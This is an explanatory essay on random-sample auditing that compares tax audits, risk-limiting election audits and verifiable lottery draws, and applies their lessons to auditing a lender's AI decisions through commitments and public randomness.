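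Tax and AI audits differ most in timing. A tax return describes a year that is over, so an audit can still establish the truth about it several years later. HMRC based the estimates it published in June 2026 on audits of small companies' returns for 2022–23 and earlier, and the IRS based its projections for 2022 largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. The lender can replace its AI system in an afternoon, so an audit result years later would describe a system that no longer exists.

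Even with prompt reviews, the lender's auditor needs time to learn about a new version. At an audit rate of 0.001, the rule selects about 33 files a day, so collecting the 299 clean files needed to rule out a flaw rate above 1 percent takes about nine days. If the lender changed its system every week, the auditor would never collect enough files on any single version. The auditor can raise the rate after each change, or treat several versions as one population and report only their combined flaw rate. The lasting effect found among taxpayers may also be weaker here, since what an auditor learns about one version may not help much in finding faults in the next.

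## Elections and lotteries: draws the public can check

Election officials in several US states let anyone check how they drew a random sample of ballots, which taxpayers cannot do with a tax authority's sample. The officials first fix a list of ballots, then roll dice in public and put the result into a published formula that observers can run themselves. Lotteries vary more in whether the public can check them. The Internet Engineering Task Force draws a committee in a way that anyone can repeat, but a rigged US lottery and a botched visa draw relied on computers that outsiders could not check.

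### How a risk-limiting audit works

Scanners count most paper ballots in the United States, and faults or attacks can make them miscount. A risk-limiting audit compares the reported result with a random sample of the paper ballots. Officials enlarge the sample until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand.

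The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported winner actually lost. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, point out that people often mistake it for the chance that the final result is wrong. That chance is usually much smaller, because most reported results are right and the audit cannot overturn a correct one.

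The audit has five steps:

1. Officials prepare a manifest, which lists every batch of ballots and the number of ballots in it. Three batches of 230, 312 and 280 ballots, for example, contain ballots 1 to 230, 231 to 542 and 543 to 822.
2. After officials have fixed the manifest and the reported results, people roll dice in public to produce a random number, the seed.
3. A published generator turns the seed into as many ballot numbers as the audit needs. Lindeman and Stark recommend one that Rivest designed around SHA-256. If it produces 254, officials fetch the 24th ballot in batch 2.
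4. People read each selected ballot by hand, following rules that officials set before the audit, and compare it with the scanner's record.
5. A stopping rule determines whether the audit can end or needs more ballots.

Suppose 10,000 people voted, and the scanners gave the winner 4,000 votes and the runner-up 3,500. Dividing the margin of 500 votes by the number of ballots gives a diluted margin m of 5 percent. For a risk limit of 10 percent, Lindeman and Stark's rule lets the audit stop after n ballots if

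n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4 × (o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)) / m

Here o₁ and o₂ are the numbers of sampled ballots on which the scanner overstated the winner's lead by one and two votes, respectively, and u₁ and u₂ are the numbers on which it understated the lead by the same amounts. If the sample contains no errors, 4.8/0.05 = 96 ballots are enough.

A short calculation shows why so few ballots suffice. If the runner-up really won or tied, errors must have added at least 500 votes to the winner's lead. One ballot can add at most two, when the scanner counts a vote for the runner-up as a vote for the winner. At least 250 of the 10,000 ballots must therefore be wrong, and the chance that 96 random draws miss all of them is at most

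(1 − 0.025)⁹⁶ = 0.088

which is below the risk limit. By this calculation 91 ballots would do, but the rule also has to remain valid when the sample contains errors.

An overstatement of one vote raises the required sample from 96 to 124 ballots. Scanners occasionally make such mistakes, for example by missing a faint mark. An overstatement of two votes raises the required sample to 236 ballots, but should be very rare. Officials who fetch ballots in groups have to read the whole group before they decide whether to stop. Otherwise, the ballots stored nearest the front would have too much influence on the result.

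This method requires a record of how the scanner read each ballot. Without one, officials can use ballot polling, which relies only on the votes in a random sample of the paper ballots. Suppose the winner reportedly received 60 percent of the valid votes. The auditors start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.18 for each sampled vote for the winner and by 0.82 for each vote for anyone else, and ignore ballots without a valid vote. Each factor is the probability of that vote if the winner's share were 59 percent, divided by its probability if the share were 50 percent. The auditors stop when the score exceeds 9.9 and start a full hand count if it falls below 0.011.

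Fourteen votes in a row for the winner would raise the score to 10.15 and end the audit. The audit examines an average of 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60 percent, and 3,860 if it is 52 percent. If auditors could check each sampled ballot against the scanner's record of it, 120 ballots without errors would also be enough for the closer race, assuming every ballot was valid.

As in tax audits, the size of the population hardly affects how large a sample is needed. California counted 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that a sample of about 97 could have confirmed Barack Obama's win there with 61 percent of the vote. The size of each sampled unit matters much more. A sample of 100 individual ballots can be almost as informative as a sample of 100 entire precincts, which would take far longer to count. For the same reason, an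 auditor estimating an AI system's flaw rate learns more from 1,000 decisions drawn individually than from 1,000 drawn in a few large batches.

### Dice, seeds and sealed envelopes

In 2006 Cordero, Wagner and Dill proposed choosing the whole sample with ten-sided dice, one for each digit. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, describes the method and its drawbacks. Four dice showing 7, 3, 2 and 3 select unit 7,323. If there is no such unit, the officials roll again. This is practical for a few dozen precincts but slow for individual ballots. When Merced County, California, sampled 198 of its 7,120 ballots in 2011, the simplest version would have taken about 278 rolls of four dice. The auditors instead used an eight-digit seed, with two digits from each of the four people present.

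Dice can also be crooked, and watching them roll does not prove they are fair. Calandrino and colleagues consider a cheat who rigs one die so that it never lands below 5. Even if he does not know which digit that die will represent, he can safely falsify the results of precincts 1,420 and 4,444, because all their digits are below 5 and the dice can no longer select them.

In the method that Calandrino and colleagues prefer, each participant privately rolls five dice ten times and seals the 50 digits in an envelope. The envelopes go into a transparent locked box. When officials open them in public, a computer combines all the digits into a seed and generates the sample, and anyone can repeat the calculation on another computer. One honest participant is enough to make the seed unpredictable. The envelopes work like commitments, and the locked box solves the last-revealer problem. If Merced's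 four contributors called out their digits in turn, the last one could have used a laptop to choose among 100 different samples.

Boulder County, Colorado, had used a similar procedure three years earlier. Five participants each threw three dice in private and folded the paper with the results, according to the *Boulder County 2008 General Election Audit*.

The disagreement over dice was partly about what voters need to understand. Calandrino and colleagues report that Cordero, Wagner and Dill wanted most citizens to understand fully why the selection method works. Calandrino and colleagues dropped this requirement because many people do not understand the statistics of an audit either. They considered it enough that people can follow the steps and that independent experts endorse the algorithm. Dice are simple, but Cordero found that some election officials were wary of them because they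 associated them with gambling, although others embraced them.

Colorado now uses dice to seed a random number generator. In November 2025, people rolled 20 ten-sided dice, one for each digit of the seed, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). The Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) invited members of the public to roll them.

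Colorado also requires counties to commit to their ballot records before the dice roll. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) require each county to check that it has one scanner record for every ballot card in the manifest and that the records add up to the reported totals. The county then hashes the file of records. Under the Secretary of State's audit rule, it uploads its hashed manifest by the tenth day after the election. The dice roll takes place on the thirteenth day, according to Verified Voting's *Colorado Audit Laws*. If a county changed its records after the roll, the new file's hash would not match the original.

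Colorado's secretary of state, not the dice roll, chooses which contests to audit. The secretary selects at least one statewide race and one more in each county by the Friday after the election, when preliminary results are already public. The secretary therefore has some discretion, but has to use it before anyone knows which ballots the auditors will read. The auditors also have to record the votes in every other race on the sampled ballots. A regulator could similarly choose which of a lender's products to audit each month, as long as it announced its choice before the beacon value appeared.

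### Checking that the ballots are all there

If someone removes a box of ballots before officials write the manifest, a random draw from the manifest cannot reveal the loss. A separate compliance audit looks for evidence that nobody has lost, added or altered ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that a risk-limiting audit might be "mere theater" without convincing evidence of this.

To check the manifest, auditors compare its ballot total with the total in the official results, and they can recount the batches that contain sampled ballots. If batch 2 holds 300 ballots instead of the 312 listed, the manifest is wrong and the risk limit may be wrong too.

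MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* describes procedural audits, in which officials check that staff signed the right forms, tested the equipment, sealed the ballots and followed the rules on who may handle them. Some jurisdictions, including some in Florida, also compare the number of ballots with the number of people recorded as having voted. This comparison uses a list of voters that the vote-counting system did not produce.

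### Where US states require these audits

The United States has no national standard for election audits, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025). As of August 2026, MIT Election Lab counts seven states that require risk-limiting audits and 36 that require traditional ones, which usually check a fixed share of machines, precincts or ballots however close the race was. Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026) lists the seven as Colorado, Georgia, Maryland, Nevada, Rhode Island, Texas and Virginia. Nine other states allow risk-limiting audits or have tried them, including Connecticut, which will require them in 2027.

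Georgia began a record 20 risk-limiting audits after the November 2026 election, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). Randomly chosen state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to start them. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that Texas held its first mandatory audit the same month. The audit covered a Senate race that Democrat James Talarico had won by 12 percentage points.

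Some Republican supporters rejected the audit in advance. Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, called it "worse than useless" because it examines only a fraction of the votes. She asked for a full paper count and a check of voters' citizenship. The activist Joe Oltmann wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit" and demanded a hand count and every chain-of-custody record.

The objection to the sample size is weak. With Lindeman and Stark's ballot-polling rule and a risk limit of 10 percent, confirming a 12-point lead between two candidates would take about 330 ballots on average. The other demands concern questions that a sample of ballots cannot answer. A risk-limiting audit checks whether officials counted the ballots correctly, not whether the voters were eligible. Oltmann's request for custody records agrees with Lindeman and Stark's own advice, because a compliance audit has to examine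 those records. An AI audit with a sound draw could face similar objections if the operator published nothing to show that its list of requests was complete.

In most states, the state or county officials who ran the election also oversee its audit. New Mexico adds an independent auditor. A public draw is especially useful when officials check their own work, because observers do not have to trust them to choose the ballots.

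### Two lotteries that went wrong

A computer drew the winning numbers for Hot Lotto, a game sold in several US states. An employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran the draw, installed software on that computer and used what he learned from it to buy winning tickets. He was convicted in 2015, and Kroll and colleagues cite the case as an example of an insider controlling the random values. Investigators later found that the software left most draws alone, but on a few dates each year it replaced the computer's unpredictable starting value with one the employee could work out beforehand.

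The numbers on those dates looked as random as any others, so players could not have detected the fraud by studying them. If the association had combined the machine's value with dice rolled in public after ticket sales closed, the employee's knowledge would not have let him predict the draw.

The US diversity visa lottery for 2012 failed by accident. Each year the State Department uses the lottery to offer 50,000 permanent resident visas to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. It published the 2012 winners in May 2011 and annulled the draw within two weeks, after about 22,000 people had learned they had won. The software had not drawn evenly from all the entries, and roughly 90 percent of the winners had applied in the first two days of a registration period of about a month. Kroll and colleagues attribute the failure to programming errors and lax management.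 The department held a new draw that summer.

In this case the list of winners revealed the fault, because the department knew when everyone had applied and the pattern was extreme. If an official had slipped ten favoured applicants into the 50,000, no statistical test would have found them.

Physical draws can also fail by accident. Kroll and colleagues mention the lottery of birthdays that the United States used from 1969 to decide the order in which men were drafted. A man's chance of being called up turned out to depend on the month he was born.

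### Drawing a committee from later public numbers

The IETF chooses its nominations committee from volunteers by a random draw, using the method Eastlake published as RFC 3797. The organisers publish a numbered list of volunteers and announce which future public numbers they will use, such as the results of particular government lotteries. Volunteers can object to the list before those numbers exist. Once the numbers are out, anyone can repeat the draw with a short program.

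Eastlake gives an example with 25 volunteers and three sources of numbers. Once sorted and joined, the numbers form the text

9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./

The program adds a counter to both ends of this text, hashes it with MD5 (an older hash function) and divides the result by 25. The remainder is 16, and since remainders start at zero, the first member is volunteer 17. The program then raises the counter by one, hashes again and divides by 24, the number of volunteers left. The remainder is 6, which selects the seventh name on the shortened list. The program repeats these steps until the committee is complete.

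The organisers need a source of randomness with at least as many possible results as the draw has outcomes. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible results, but 100 volunteers can form about 17 trillion committees of ten. If that lottery were the only source, most committees could never be drawn, so it makes sense to combine several sources.

The method is easy to check because the list is short and public. A volunteer can see whether her name is on it and whether she recognises the others. Visa applicants and borrowers want their names kept secret, so a lottery among them needs another way to commit to the list.

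### Kroll and colleagues' redesign of the visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues want people to be able to verify procedural regularity, their term for an authority applying the same announced rules to everyone. The authority must use one policy for every decision and fix it before knowing whom the decisions will concern. Others must be able to reproduce each decision from the policy and its inputs, and no one with an interest in the result can have control over any random inputs. Procedural regularity does not make the policy a good one, since a lender could meet all these requirements while applying an unfair credit rule.

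Random choices make it hard to prove that a process followed its rules. Kroll and colleagues imagine a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. If an official reports tails, nobody can show that the result was improper.

Kroll and colleagues derive every random choice in a program from a single recorded seed. The authority must also fix the order of the cases before it learns the seed. Otherwise it could compute the random values in advance and move a favoured applicant to a winning position.

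Kroll and colleagues find weaknesses in every common source of seeds. Someone can load dice, or put lottery balls in a freezer and pick out the cold ones. Some people distrust NIST's beacon because of the agency's links to the National Security Agency. They propose mixing several sources, so that each person needs to trust only one of them. For example, an applicant could write a short random number on her form, and the authority would combine it with her identification number and a secret value it had committed to long before.

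An insider who knows the secret value could still tell a friend which number to write. The fullest version of the proposal adds a random value from a trusted third party, which prevents this if that value appears after registration closes.

In the US visa lottery, the State Department divides applicants into six regions by country of birth, puts each region's applicants in random order and takes a calculated number from the top of each list. Its software obtained random numbers from the computer's operating system, so not even the department could repeat a draw. Some applicants suspected the US government of favouring certain people. Winners could face reprisals at home from people who took a visa as proof of secret collaboration with the United States.

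Publishing everything would not solve this, because applicants do not want others to know that they applied. Publishing anonymous record numbers would not work either, since an official could wait for the draw and then assign a winning number to a friend. Kroll and colleagues propose the following instead:

1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its software in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.
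2. It publishes a commitment to the data in every application.
3. A public ceremony, or a group of non-governmental organisations working with the department, produces the seed.
4. The department runs the draw and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, applied to the committed applications, gives the announced result.
5. An oversight body reads the software to confirm that it follows the law.

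The proof lets outsiders verify the result without learning who applied. If someone challenges the result in court, the department can open the commitments under a protective order. Refusing would weaken its case, because US civil courts can presume that electronic evidence a party deliberately destroyed was unfavourable to that party. An audit rule can apply the same principle without a trial by counting every missing file as flawed.

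Under this design, the department could still commit to invented applications and, if one of them won, give the visa to anyone it liked. Kroll and colleagues concede that proving the list contains only real applicants is technically difficult, and they refer to research on electronic voting for possible methods. They leave the full technical analysis of the new lottery to other work.

### Why AI requests are the hardest case

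| Field | Who holds the list | When it is fixed | Who supplies the randomness | Who can verify the draw | Can the audited party react to selection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax audits | The tax authority | After taxpayers file | The tax authority | Only the authority | It cannot change the filed return |
| Risk-limiting election audits | Election officials | Before the dice roll | People rolling dice in public | Anyone with the manifest and the seed | Only by tampering with stored ballots |
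| Lotteries | The organiser, which may publish it | Before the draw, if the organiser commits to it | The organiser's computer, or public numbers as in RFC 3797 | Nobody outside in the first case, anyone in the second | The organiser can redraw or alter entries unless it has fixed both |
| AI requests | The operator | Again and again, at each deadline | The auditor, a beacon or both | Anyone with the committed list | Yes, unless the selection value appears after the answer and the commitment |

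AI requests are hard to audit mainly because the audited party writes much of the evidence. Lindeman and Stark want voting systems to be "software independent", so that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Paper provides this independence because the voter marks the ballot and the scanner only reads it. With an AI system, the user writes the request, but the operator's software writes the answer and the log entry. The nearest equivalent to a paper ballot is the signed receipt that the user keeps. The receipt is better in one respect, because a borrower can look for her own application on the list, while ballot secrecy prevents a voter from finding her ballot among the others.

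The stream of requests also has no natural end. An election closes once, and Colorado can leave three days between the manifest deadline and the dice roll. A chatbot operator that draws a sample every hour has to close 8,760 lists a year, each before its selection value appears. Rolling dice in public that often is impractical, so the operator needs an electronic beacon. Such frequent deadlines also give the operator more opportunities to miss one and blame the network.

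The number of ballots in an election has an outside limit because officials register voters and record who has voted. Many AI services let anyone open an account, including the operator's own staff. Suppose the lender's million applications contain 20,000 flawed decisions, and the lender then sends itself another million easy applications through ordinary accounts. Every request is on the list and every receipt is valid, but the flaw rate falls from 2 to 1 percent. The lender's auditor can check applicants against a credit bureau's records, but an auditor of an anonymous chatbot may have no outside list of real users.

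Election officials can also count every ballot if the sample leaves doubt about the winner. The lender's auditor can't review every decision, because there are far too many in a month to read. An AI audit therefore needs a different response to a bad or inconclusive sample, such as raising the audit rate the following month or suspending the system until the lender has repaired it.
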